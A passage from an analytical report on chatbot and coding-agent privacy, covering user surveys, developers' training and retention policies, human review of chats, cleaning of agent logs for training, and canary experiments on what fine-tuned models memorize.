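| Participant not informed | −4.15* | +2.42* |
| Participant informed but not asked | −0.37 | +0.23 |
| Chats not anonymous | −1.36* | +1.12 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03* | +2.33* |
| Recipient is a big technology company | +1.28 | +0.18 |
| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.71 | +0.08 |
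| Only chats about social life and relationships | −1.50 | +1.31 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about procedural safeguards and make little distinction between recipients or purposes. Removing all three safeguards lowered the estimated rating only from about 41 to 34, and even the best-protected scenario was rated below the midpoint of the scale.

The evidence on consent is also weaker than the paper's emphasis on "informed consent" suggests. Participants objected to data collection when nobody told them about it, but they rated being informed and being asked for consent similarly. The vignettes did not specify whether those asked had agreed. The experiment therefore supports giving notice, but provides almost no evidence that users prefer opt-in to notice alone.

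I would not conclude from the table that purpose is irrelevant to users, because other answers in the same survey suggest that it matters. Participants were fairly willing to give a chatbot their chat history in return for more personal replies (62.9 out of 100), lukewarm about using it to improve search results (47.7), and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). These questions were not in the original preregistered plan, but they cover different uses of the same data. The vignettes may have been too similar for participants to notice the purpose. Half of the participants finished the survey in 17.5 minutes or less, which leaves an average of at most 35 seconds per vignette, even if they spent no time on anything else.

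Every vignette also described chats being passed to another organisation. None described OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, training on chats it already held, which is the most common form of reuse.

### Sensitive chats and what people type anyway

Eighty-two per cent of the participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, they considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Yet 47 per cent had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35 per cent about their finances, 27 per cent for mental health support and 13 per cent for legal guidance. They also had little faith that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100 on average.

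This kind of gap between concern and behaviour, which researchers often call a privacy paradox, need not be a contradiction, because the behaviour involves a different flow of information from the one people worry about. A company could argue that people's conduct shows what they really accept, but typing a question about a rash shows only that the user wants an answer to it.

Some users also keep using chatbots because they see no real alternative. At the 2026 symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented a survey of 598 people about the sharing of AI-generated inferences and predictions. Participants who felt more resigned about digital privacy judged this sharing less appropriate, so their resignation does not appear to be a form of approval. The figures for topics may exaggerate how much people confide, since someone who asked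 how much protein is in an egg could have ticked "health or wellness".

### What the policies allowed in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded the documents by hand, mostly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law, and used the policies in force in May 2025, with a later update for Anthropic. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's privacy policy did not mention AI training.

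Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. It also excluded uploaded files and blurred faces in images. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that they "may" de-identify personal data, and the other three made no such commitment. Four of the six developers appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only for teenagers who opted in.

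Users would have struggled to discover all this. OpenAI alone spread the relevant terms over at least six documents, and even researchers like King and colleagues found the material hard to reconcile. Their own account is sometimes inconsistent too. They write that Google offered no clear way to opt out, but they list one in a table.

### Defaults in late 2026

OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' chats by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. It does not train on temporary chats, but may keep a copy for 30 days for safety. It removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for legal or security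 reasons. The legal exception applied from April to September 2025, when a dispute with the New York Times led OpenAI to keep storing some user data, with access limited to a small legal and security team.

Anthropic changed its policy more. Until September 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that users would have to choose whether to allow training. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the pop-up shown to existing users, which had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already on, labelled "Help improve Claude". Anyone who clicked the button without turning off the switch agreed to training. Users could put off the decision until 28 September, a date that Anthropic later moved to 8 October for the policy as a whole.

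Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The consumer setting that controls this also covers sessions with its coding tool. Anthropic does not use deleted chats in future training. Turning the setting off also stops future use, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models already trained and in training runs that have begun. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that, whatever the setting, the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

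The table combines these pages with the findings of King and colleagues for the other four companies.

| Developer | Consumer chats used in training | How long it keeps chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, with exceptions | Accounts from 13; no exclusion from training stated in 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, if a switch that was preset to on stays on | Five years, or 30 days without training | No accounts allowed |
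| Google, May 2025 | Yes; opt-out hard to find | 18 months by default; three years for chats that people review | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Limited for most chats | Excluded from training |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes; no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | Accounts from 13; no stated exclusion |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Yes, judging by a notice in the chatbot | No fixed limit | Unclear |

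Anthropic says on its pages that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to", while King and colleagues class the policy as an opt-out. The pop-up did require users to act, which is more than most developers have done. But clicking "Accept" to get back to work is a different sort of choice from turning on a setting that was off.

### People who read the chats

Training on chats often involves human readers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live and what they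 have used ChatGPT for before. OpenAI first runs a "Privacy Filter" model over the text, but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

Other developers also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed that it removes account identifiers and then has people review chats from users who have the training setting on, and Google's Gemini displays a notice about human review. In 2025, contractors for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information in chats, and the reporters identified at least one user. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that they may see some when working on projects to personalise its AI.

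On 16 September 2026, two days after the Project Lily report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI can point to its help page, which discloses that authorised staff and service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. In an earlier privacy suit over its disclosure of user data, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented through its terms of use and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

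As with Meta's glasses, the plaintiffs' better argument is probably about the impression users get, since the disclosure exists but few people will find it. Cox asked OpenAI where it told users about human review, and OpenAI replied only after publication, pointing to a help page.

Consent through terms of service is even weaker for children. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes a complaint filed on 13 October on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's terms are void for minors, and that OpenAI trains on details ChatGPT draws out of children about their health, families and friendships. No court has ruled on either case.

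### People who appear in someone else's chats

The children's complaint mentions families, who never opened an account. Adults also write about other people. In the survey, 21 per cent of participants had discussed personal relationships with ChatGPT and 53 per cent had used it for help with their jobs. It is hard to ask for advice about a marriage without describing a spouse, and a manager who wants help with a difficult appraisal will probably describe the employee.

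Suppose a woman texts her brother about a miscarriage, and he pastes her message into ChatGPT to ask how he should reply. He is now the sender, OpenAI is the recipient, and she is the subject. If he has opted out of training, his choice also covers her message, but he may have made it for an unrelated reason, such as keeping his own tax questions private. If he clicks thumbs down because the suggested reply is cold, OpenAI may use the whole conversation to train its models despite his opt-out.

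Her settings don't affect his chats, and his opt-out doesn't cover their mother, who may also ask a chatbot about the miscarriage. If one user in five opts out and three relatives each discuss it with a chatbot, the chance that all three have opted out is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, assuming they decide independently.

De-identification also protects users more than the people they mention. Removing usernames hides the brother's identity from a reviewer but leaves his sister's name in the text unless a filter removes it.

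When a man pastes his sister's message into a chatbot, she cannot opt out of training on it, because the setting belongs to his account. He could ask her permission first, which would respect the terms on which she sent it better than any setting, but few people will do this for a thirty-second question. Surveys of chatbot users do not represent her either. Every participant in the Tran survey used ChatGPT, and every vignette described the participant's own conversations.

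### Can a survey establish the norm?

A survey can show what people believe about a practice, which is useful in the first stage of Nissenbaum's evaluation, but it cannot show that the practice is justified. The sister would still have a complaint if most users approved of training on her message, and some medical use of chats might save enough lives to be worth defending even if most users disapproved of it. Participants at the symposium found that even describing norms is difficult while the norms are still forming, because it is unclear whether an analyst is reporting a norm or proposing one.

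Survey respondents also disagreed widely, so the average appropriateness rating of 37.6 does not amount to a shared rule. The ratings had a standard deviation of 31 points on a 100-point scale, with many people seeing little wrong with a scenario and many others rejecting it outright.

What users predict companies will do and what they think companies have a right to do are also easy to confuse in surveys. A user may predict that a company will read her chats and still think it has no right to. The low score for "my chats will stay private" is a prediction. If a court or regulator treated it as the norm, companies could weaken users' protection by behaving badly until nobody was surprised.

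This is the danger of context gaming, which Noah Apthorpe says can work through manipulative interface design. Anthropic's preset switch could have this effect whether or not anyone intended it. After a few years, a survey might find that most Claude users have training turned on and regard it as normal. That finding would seem to support the preset, even though the preset had helped to produce it.

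Companies can also raise users' expectations of privacy. While resisting the New York Times's demand for user data, OpenAI warned that the newspaper's lawyers and "paid consultants" would see it, and described planned security features that would make chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Few readers of that statement would guess that OpenAI's own paid contractors read chats. OpenAI can fairly reply that its contractors work under confidentiality rules and that users can opt out of this kind of review. But reassurance encourages people to type freely, and OpenAI can cite its help page if they complain.

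Apthorpe's remedy is to also test for data minimisation, meaning whether a company needs the data for its stated purpose. The two tests have different weaknesses, so a company that games one may still fail the other. I doubt this helps much with chatbot training, where the stated purpose is often just to improve the model, which almost any conversation can do.

Researchers could still improve on existing surveys by describing in-house training explicitly, asking people how they would feel about appearing in a friend's chats, and including people who do not use chatbots. To measure context gaming directly, they could show some participants a switch with a preset choice and others a switch with no choice selected, then ask both groups a month later what they consider acceptable.

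### The case for training by default

Developers have a serious argument for training on users' chats by default. OpenAI says that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Project Lily's reviewers, for example, were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less, and several lawsuits claim that an excessively agreeable model contributed to suicides. Paid testers would struggle to invent realistic messages spanning weeks from someone in despair. Microsoft says that varied conversations help its chatbot understand regional languages and cultural references. If only enthusiasts volunteered their chats, the models might serve them best. Each user also benefits from what the model learned from everyone else, and those who object can opt out.

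The benefits are a better argument for collecting real chats than for training on them unless users opt out. Most people never change a default, as King and colleagues point out, so the setting mainly reflects the company's choice. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing feel selfish. Developers already leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees, so they can evidently run a chatbot on those terms, even if consumers' chats help improve the models that businesses buy.

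A fairer design would ask each new user once, with neither answer preselected, whether the company may train on their conversations, and would ask separately whether people may read them. The company would lose a lot of data only if most users said no, and that loss would come from users it had wrongly counted as willing under the old default.

The brother would still be the one answering, not his sister. Developers already run software that looks for personal details in chats, and they could use it to exclude from training whole conversations about other people's health or relationships, whatever the account holder has chosen. They would then lose some of the conversations they most need, because people in distress write about their families, and a flattering chatbot can hurt those users most.

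## Coding-agent logs: what they contain and how they are cleaned for training

The brother who asked a chatbot about his sister's miscarriage pasted in her message himself, but a coding agent can come across such messages on its own because it searches the user's files for whatever its task seems to need. The agent's log is the stored record of the session: the user's instructions, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, their results and its replies. Researchers also call these logs traces or trajectories.

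### What one session records

In this invented session, a freelance programmer maintains the billing system of a small company that sells till software to shops. He keeps the code in his own GitHub account and pays for his own coding agent. He asks the agent to fix a bug that sometimes charges customers twice after a refund.

| Entry in the log | What it contains | Whom it is about | What that person chose to disclose |
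|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A description of the bug | The programmer | All of it, to the agent |
| Result of a database query | Names, e-mail addresses and payments of 40 customers, with staff notes such as "late again, getting divorced" | The customers | Contact details, to the company, for billing; a clerk wrote the notes |
| E-mail thread | A baker wants her money back. She runs the only bakery on an island, which she names, and had to close for six weeks while her husband was in a rehabilitation clinic | The baker, her husband and the support worker who replied | The baker told the support worker, to get a refund; her husband told the company nothing |
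| Settings file | The password to the customer database | The company and, indirectly, every customer | Nothing; a developer stored it for the software to use |
| Final reply | A message that the bug is fixed and that the agent checked the baker's account, with her name | The baker | Nothing; the agent copied her name from the e-mail |

The programmer wrote only the first entry and may never look at the others. The agent's reading of the baker's e-mail to find the double charge arguably still serves the purpose she wrote it for. Training a model on the e-mail does not, and her husband never agreed to either use.

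Real logs are just as detailed. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions collected from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both tools save a log of every session by default, with the raw text of the user's messages, the agent's commands and the commands' output. Only the model's reasoning is encrypted. The median session had 25 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, but a few very long sessions raised the average to 101.

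Before publishing their collection, Zhu and colleagues replaced the identifiers with pseudonyms and deleted all the messages and tool text, leaving little more than timings and lengths. That was enough for their study of how to run agents efficiently, but a model could not learn to fix a billing bug from it. A company that wants to train on logs therefore has to keep much more of the text.

### GitHub's policy

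GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, began training by default on individual users' sessions with Copilot, its coding assistant, on 24 April 2026. The "interaction data" it may use includes what users type, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, repository structure, and ratings. The policy applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists the Max plan.

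Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and work in enterprise-owned repositories are exempt. According to GitHub's FAQ, the exemption also covers anyone whose account is a member of, or a collaborator with, a paying organisation. The programmer in the example is not exempt, because his client has no paid GitHub account.

Users can opt out in their settings, and anyone who had already refused an earlier form of collection remains opted out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), an opt-out stops collection from that point on. GitHub may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft, which may use it to develop their own AI. It may not share the data with outside AI companies for their own training. According to the FAQ, contractors may help GitHub with training. GitHub also says it uses filters to remove sensitive data, but doesn't explain how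 they work.

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. It says it chose the phrase deliberately, because Copilot processes private code while someone is using it, and that code may go into training. If the customer table is a file in the programmer's private repository, GitHub won't train on the stored copy, but once the agent reads the table, its rows presumably count as input that may go into training. The promise therefore covers less as agents read more, and an agent looking for a bug may open a large part of a repository.

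Storage periods have lengthened too. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would keep Copilot chats on its website for as long as the account exists, instead of for 28 days, starting no earlier than 28 September.

### Claude Code's settings

On consumer plans, the same training setting and storage periods apply to Claude Code sessions as to chats. For business customers, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard storage period of 30 days and rules out training on their code or prompts unless they choose to provide them for that purpose.

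When training is on, Anthropic may use the whole session. It excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless that content is "directly copied" into the conversation, according to Anthropic's privacy centre. Whether Anthropic can train on the baker's e-mail may therefore depend on how the agent reached it. The raw e-mail is excluded if the agent used a connector to the company's mail service, but it is probably part of the session if the programmer had saved the thread in a project folder. It is also unclear whether the rule excludes a sentence that the agent itself repeats from an e-mail.

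Claude Code sometimes asks users separately whether Anthropic may look at a session to improve the product. If the user agrees, the software removes text that matches known access-key patterns and uploads everything else unchanged, including source code and file contents. Anthropic keeps these logs for up to six months and does not train on them. In the billing session, this redaction would leave the baker's e-mail intact. It might also miss the database password, because a password someone made up may not look like an access key.

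Turning off training on a user's data does not necessarily stop a coding agent from uploading it. In *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, 林 and 郑 describe how a blogger known as ferstar examined ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Zhipu, in September 2026. He found that it uploaded whole projects with their edit histories. One setting controlled whether Zhipu could train on the data and another whether its server indexed the data, but the uploads continued with both off. The edit history bypassed the filter for password files, so ZCode also uploaded passwords that a programmer had deleted long ago. Zhipu apologised, blamed a feature that was on by default, and said it destroyed the data after use.

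### The argument over real sessions

GitHub's announcement was unpopular. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on the company's discussion page. Commenters there are not a fair sample of Copilot's users, but some of their objections are strong. One is that private code can end up in training data through ordinary use of the product. Another, mentioned by HotHardware, is that developers do not want to train their own replacements for free.

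Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter article from early 2026, objects that users cannot delete data they share by mistake. Its author imagines asking Claude Code to build a note-taking app in a folder that turns out to contain a medical record. At the time, the author could find no major coding agent that let individual subscribers delete a single session from the company's servers. Anthropic's documentation now explains how to delete sessions run on its website, but not how to delete the server copies of sessions run on a user's own computer.

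The companies argue that logs are useful for training because they contain information that finished code leaves out. A public repository contains the version that worked, while a log also contains the failed attempts and the user's complaints about them. In SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 18,000 sessions from 707 open repositories, only 59.4 per cent of the code that agents produced survived into the saved versions of the projects. In the Claude Code sessions that the researchers analysed, 45.7 per cent of users' turns contained a correction, a rejection or a report of failure.

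GitHub says it saw "meaningful improvements" after training on sessions from Microsoft employees, with users accepting more suggestions in several programming languages. It gave no figures, and accepted suggestions can still be wrong, but the claim is believable. GitHub's experience also shows that a company can start with its own staff, although GitHub argues that it needs a wider range of users.

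These are good reasons to want the programmer's corrections, but weaker reasons to want the baker's e-mail, which has little to do with how refunds work. It is hard to separate the two in a log, though, because part of the agent's skill is finding the relevant line in a mass of other people's text.

### How TrajLong cleans its logs

Companies rarely describe their filters in detail. One exception is Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJLONG*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and two universities. They trained models on logs of real software and office work, which they say they collected with the users' knowledge and authorization. They used three privacy filters:

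1. **Replacing identifiers.** Software looks for names, e-mail addresses, phone and card numbers, passwords, access keys, personal file paths and internal web domains. It matches patterns, checks the surrounding text and, where possible, verifies the format of a number. It then substitutes invented values of the same type, using the same substitute throughout a session.
2. **Excluding organisations.** The researchers discard the whole session if it contains prominent company identifiers or involves internal documents.
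3. **Screening for meaning.** A language model judges whether the task involves sensitive personal information or a confidential company project. If so, they discard the whole session.

The first filter would replace the baker's name with the same false name in the customer table, the e-mail and the final reply, so a model could still learn that all three concern the same customer. The second filter would probably discard the session anyway, because a company's customer table and support e-mails are internal documents. Discarding the whole session is safer than cutting out sentences, since the baker's details are scattered through the log, but the training data would then include fewer examples of work on real billing systems.

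Peng and colleagues describe these filters but don't report how many sessions each one removed or how many private details it missed. After all the cleaning, including checks for quality and harmful tasks, their two collections held 127,153 training records of coding and 159,017 of searching, with repeated records counted separately. Readers can't tell from these totals what share of sessions the semantic screening removed.

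### What pattern matching misses

Even if the first filter worked perfectly on the baker's e-mail, the text would still say that she runs the only bakery on a named island and closed it for six weeks while her husband was in rehabilitation. Anyone who lives there would know who she is, yet the text would contain no personal name, number or address for a pattern to match. Replacing the island's name would help, but a neighbour might still recognise her from the six-week closure alone.

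TrajLong uses semantic screening because sensitive information can survive the removal of identifiers. The husband's illness is hard to detect because it takes up one sentence, while the coding logs average about 82,600 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The screening model also has to judge whether the task involves sensitive information, and fixing a double charge does not sound sensitive. If the e-mail thread came from a village football club rather than a company, the organisation filter might not catch it either, which would leave only the screening model.

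How much the details that survive cleaning matter depends on which parts of the log the model learns to predict. In ordinary pretraining, the model's prediction of every token is scored. Peng and colleagues give each token a weight of 1 if its prediction is scored and 0 if it serves only as context. A common method, called masking, gives users' requests and tool results a weight of 0. Only 22.5 per cent of the tokens in the coding logs are then scored, nearly all of them the agent's own reasoning, commands and replies. With masking, training would not directly teach the model to reproduce the baker's e-mail, but it would still teach the model to produce the final reply, which repeats her name.

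TrajLong instead rearranges the logs into exercises and sets mₜ to 1 everywhere, so the model learns to predict the tool results too. In one type of exercise, the model must reproduce a particular passage from the log word for word. The exercises seem to work. On 12 tests of agent skills, a 14-billion-parameter model did better after each type of exercise than after fine-tuning alone, and a mixture of all three types beat training on the original logs, masked or not. Developers therefore have a reason to train on tool results, the part of a log most likely to contain other people's details. Experiments with planted secrets can test how much of such a detail a model retains and whether anyone could prove that a company had used a particular log.

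### What redaction costs

Removing more text does not reliably make a log safer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this on logs that a company might share with an engineer to diagnose an agent's failure. They built three artificial data-processing workflows with invented customers and ran them 240 times, planting a fault in 210 of the runs. They prepared 15 versions of the log for each run. A diagnostic program used each version to propose a repair, which they carried out and checked. A simulated attacker then tried to pick out the customer from a list of 32.

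In one run, someone requested customer A's 64 records and the workflow returned 16 of customer B's. To repair the fault, the program had to detect that the request and the records concerned different customers. Pattern matching had replaced both customers' identifiers with blanks, so the program could not compare them and did nothing. But the patterns had missed an encoded copy of A's e-mail address in a notification, and the attacker decoded it.

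The table gives totals for some of the versions. "Exposed" means a full identifier or e-mail address of the customer remained in the log. "Singled out" means the attacker ranked this customer above all the others.

| Version of the log | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer exposed, of 240 | Customer singled out, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Pattern matching | 140 | 163 | 225 |
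| Selected fields deleted | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Presidio, a standard tool for removing personal data | 184 | 235 | 202 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, new for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The original log exposed every customer, but an attacker could single out only 65 because the log also named other customers, who tied with the right one as the best match. Pattern matching made the attacker's job easier because it removed many of those other customers but left fragments of the right customer's identifier. In the comparison-facts version, the company gives only the results of comparisons, such as whether the records belong to the requested customer. The pseudonym version keeps the records but gives each customer a consistent false identity, so the engineer's program can make the comparison itself.

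Xu and colleagues wrote a second diagnostic program with different rules. Of the 42 faulty test cases, it produced correct outputs in all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts and 28 with pattern matching. A summary that contains everything one program needs may omit something that another would use. This favours pseudonyms for training, because nobody knows in advance what a model will learn from a log.

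The zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software to replace the same forms of identifier that the attacker searched for. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs with any of the 15 versions. Removing seven counts from the comparison-facts version stopped this attack without reducing the number of repairs the first program made. Like the six-week closure in the baker's e-mail, the number of records identifies a customer to someone who already knows a little about her.

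Agents also copy details from one place to another. In another test, a small language model ran the workflow, and the researchers deleted the fields that named the customer. The agent's explanations, commands and results still exposed the customer in 127 of 144 runs.

The study measured repairs rather than training, and its customers were artificial. Even so, it supports TrajLong's choice of consistent substitutes over blanks, and it also supports changing the substitutes between sessions. When Xu and colleagues kept the same pseudonyms across runs, an attacker could tell without error which pairs of logs involved the same customer and data. Using new pseudonyms for each run made this linking less accurate in all three workflows, though it was still very accurate in one.

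### Why business accounts are exempt

GitHub and Anthropic leave business customers' logs out of training because their contracts require it. GitHub points enterprises to their Data Protection Agreement, which the new policy does not change. A business that buys hundreds of licences has trade secrets, duties to its own customers, and lawyers who read the terms, and it can switch to another vendor. It can also restrict how its staff use these tools. Washington State University, for example, bars the use of personal Copilot plans on its code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval, according to its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*.

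Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its most capable models, and their replies, for 30 days for safety purposes, even for customers who had arranged for it to store nothing (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). This rule covers storage, not training. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November the company began letting enterprise customers keep this material on their own servers.

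An individual user has a settings switch instead of a negotiated contract. People whose information appears in that user's logs have neither. The baker, for example, is not GitHub's customer and doesn't know which coding agent her software supplier's freelancer uses.

The companies can reply that the exemption protects people like her in practice, because most customer databases belong to businesses and most businesses have business accounts. This is probably true of large firms, but less true of freelancers, very small companies, and volunteers who keep a club's membership list. The protection also wrongly depends on the programmer's licence, since her words, the company she sent them to, and her reason for writing are the same whichever licence he has. If the till company had given him a Copilot Business licence, her e-mail would have stayed out of training. Because he pays for a Pro plan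 and has never changed the default, GitHub may use it.

Data Leverage suggests giving individuals the same terms as enterprises. That would protect the baker without requiring her to do anything, but GitHub and Anthropic would lose most of the real sessions they now train on, including the corrections that make those sessions valuable. A narrower rule would exclude e-mails, database results and similar records from training on every plan. Anthropic already excludes raw content from connectors, and it could also exclude the same e-mail when the agent reads it from a folder.

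TrajLong's results suggest that models would perform worse under this rule, since tool results are useful for training. Developers could recover some of the loss by having an agent repeat the task with a made-up customer table and e-mails. The training set would still include the programmer's complaint that the first repair still charged people twice, without any information about the baker's husband.

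## Planted-secret experiments: what models retain and whether training use can be detected

If a developer trained a model on the billing session, nobody could look up the baker's e-mail in the model's weights. Researchers therefore study what models retain by using canaries, artificial records that contain made-up secrets. They plant the canaries in the training data, train a model and then test it for the secrets. Since they wrote the records, they know what each secret was, how often it appeared and what text surrounded it.

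*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used canaries to test which details a model stores. It found that a model can write out a secret hundreds of times during training and hardly store it, provided it could copy the secret from its input each time. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a Google study, used canaries to test whether an outsider can tell that a company has trained on documents despite promising not to. Under favourable conditions, the test caught about two in three violators.

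### Scoring a planted secret

Suppose a canary gives Noel Adler's code as 2893. After training, a researcher shows the model the text that leads up to the code and computes the probability it gives to each of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes. The position of 2893 in that list, from most to least likely, is its rank. Exposure, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the rank into a score:

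exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With 10,000 candidates, the first term is about 13.29. If the true code ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is at its maximum of about 13.29. At rank 100 the exposure is about 6.64, half the maximum, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying the codes in the model's order. If a model was not trained on the canary, the rank of 2893 is down to chance and will typically be near 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1. Scores around 1 therefore mean that the test found no memorization.

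Exposure picks up traces too weak to appear in a model's replies, but a high score does not guarantee that the model will produce the secret. In one of the OpenAI experiments, the right code ranked first in 199 of 216 tests, but the model wrote it out in only 73 of them. The maximum score also depends on the number of candidates. For longer codes with trillions of possible values, Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked the true code against 19,999 decoys, so a perfect score of 14.29 meant only that the true code ranked above those decoys.

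Other measures can be more misleading. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) averaged a model's prediction error over the first 20 tokens of a reply, which left out the last four of the secret's 13 tokens. After further training on unrelated data, the average error barely changed, although the model now failed to reproduce the secret in 7 of 60 tests. In another run, the average error rose, but nearly all of the increase came from the introductory words, and the model still reproduced every secret. The researchers chose these cases after the fact from one small set-up, but the cases are a good reason to report exposure and actual recovery separately, as the OpenAI study does.

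### The OpenAI experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and scored only the model's predictions of the reply. They ran four tasks:

| Task | Models | Secret in each canary | Training examples per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting rough e-mails in a formal style | Qwen3, four sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Four-digit code in the signature | 66,176 |
| Answering questions about financial tables | The same four Qwen3 models | Four-digit request number | 26,418 |
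| Sorting bank customers' queries by topic | GPT-OSS-20B | Four-digit request number, next to a customer's name | 10,003 |
| Finding buttons and fields in screenshots | Four vision-language models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters | Code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, which the model had to type | 10,000 |

The canaries replaced ordinary examples, so adding more of them did not lengthen training. The e-mail task was a simple test bed, but the models also learned something useful on the other three tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, sorted 56.1 per cent of the bank queries correctly before fine-tuning and more than 91 per cent afterwards.

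The secret always appeared in the reply that the model had to learn, but the input varied. In the visible condition, Noel Adler's rough draft ended with his code, 2893, and the model could copy it into the polished version. In the redacted condition, the draft had "[redacted]" instead of the code, but the reply still contained it. In the encoded conditions, the draft gave the code either as the binary number 00101101001101 or as a row of fruit names. The fruit code kept the first digit, added each later digit to the one before it, and kept only the last digit of each sum. It then gave each resulting digit a fruit name, so 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry". After training, the researchers hid the code from the input in every condition and measured its exposure.

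### Why copying leaves so little behind

Median exposure was much higher for redacted codes than for visible ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median for codes visible during training stayed below 1.2 even after each had appeared 64 times. For redacted codes, it reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the screenshot models, the median was 1.39 after 128 appearances with visible codes, and it reached the maximum of 14.29 after four appearances with redacted ones.

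The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers put in a different code, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new one every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 91.2 per cent of the tests.

The training objective explains most of this. Fine-tuning reduces the same kind of sum as pretraining, −Σ log p, but here only over the tokens of the reply. If the code is in the input and the model already gives each digit a probability of 99 per cent, each digit adds about 0.01 to this sum (in natural logarithms). Training then has almost no error to correct, and any correction mostly improves copying, which works equally well for every customer. Without the code in the input, the model at first gives each digit a probability of about 10 per cent, and each digit adds 2.3. Training can reduce that error only by connecting 2893 with something else in the record, such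 as Noel Adler's name, and an attacker can later use that connection. This explanation assumes that the model can already copy, and Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that a model without that skill might memorize visible secrets too.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different experiment. They wrote artificial files about job applicants and trained small models to give each applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from other facts in the file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and stored almost nothing about individual applicants. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models linked each number to the applicant's name instead.

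The encoded codes usually fell between the two extremes, most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With four appearances per canary, its median exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 when the characters in the displayed code were reversed, and 3.05 when each letter and digit was shifted four places along. Doing both, with all eight characters reversed, raised it to 8.76. The input still determined the answer completely, but the answer was harder for the model to work out. In the e-mail task, two models that had seen each binary code 64 times could convert every code from their training data but none of 256 new ones. They had evidently learned which familiar string went with which code, but not the full conversion rule.

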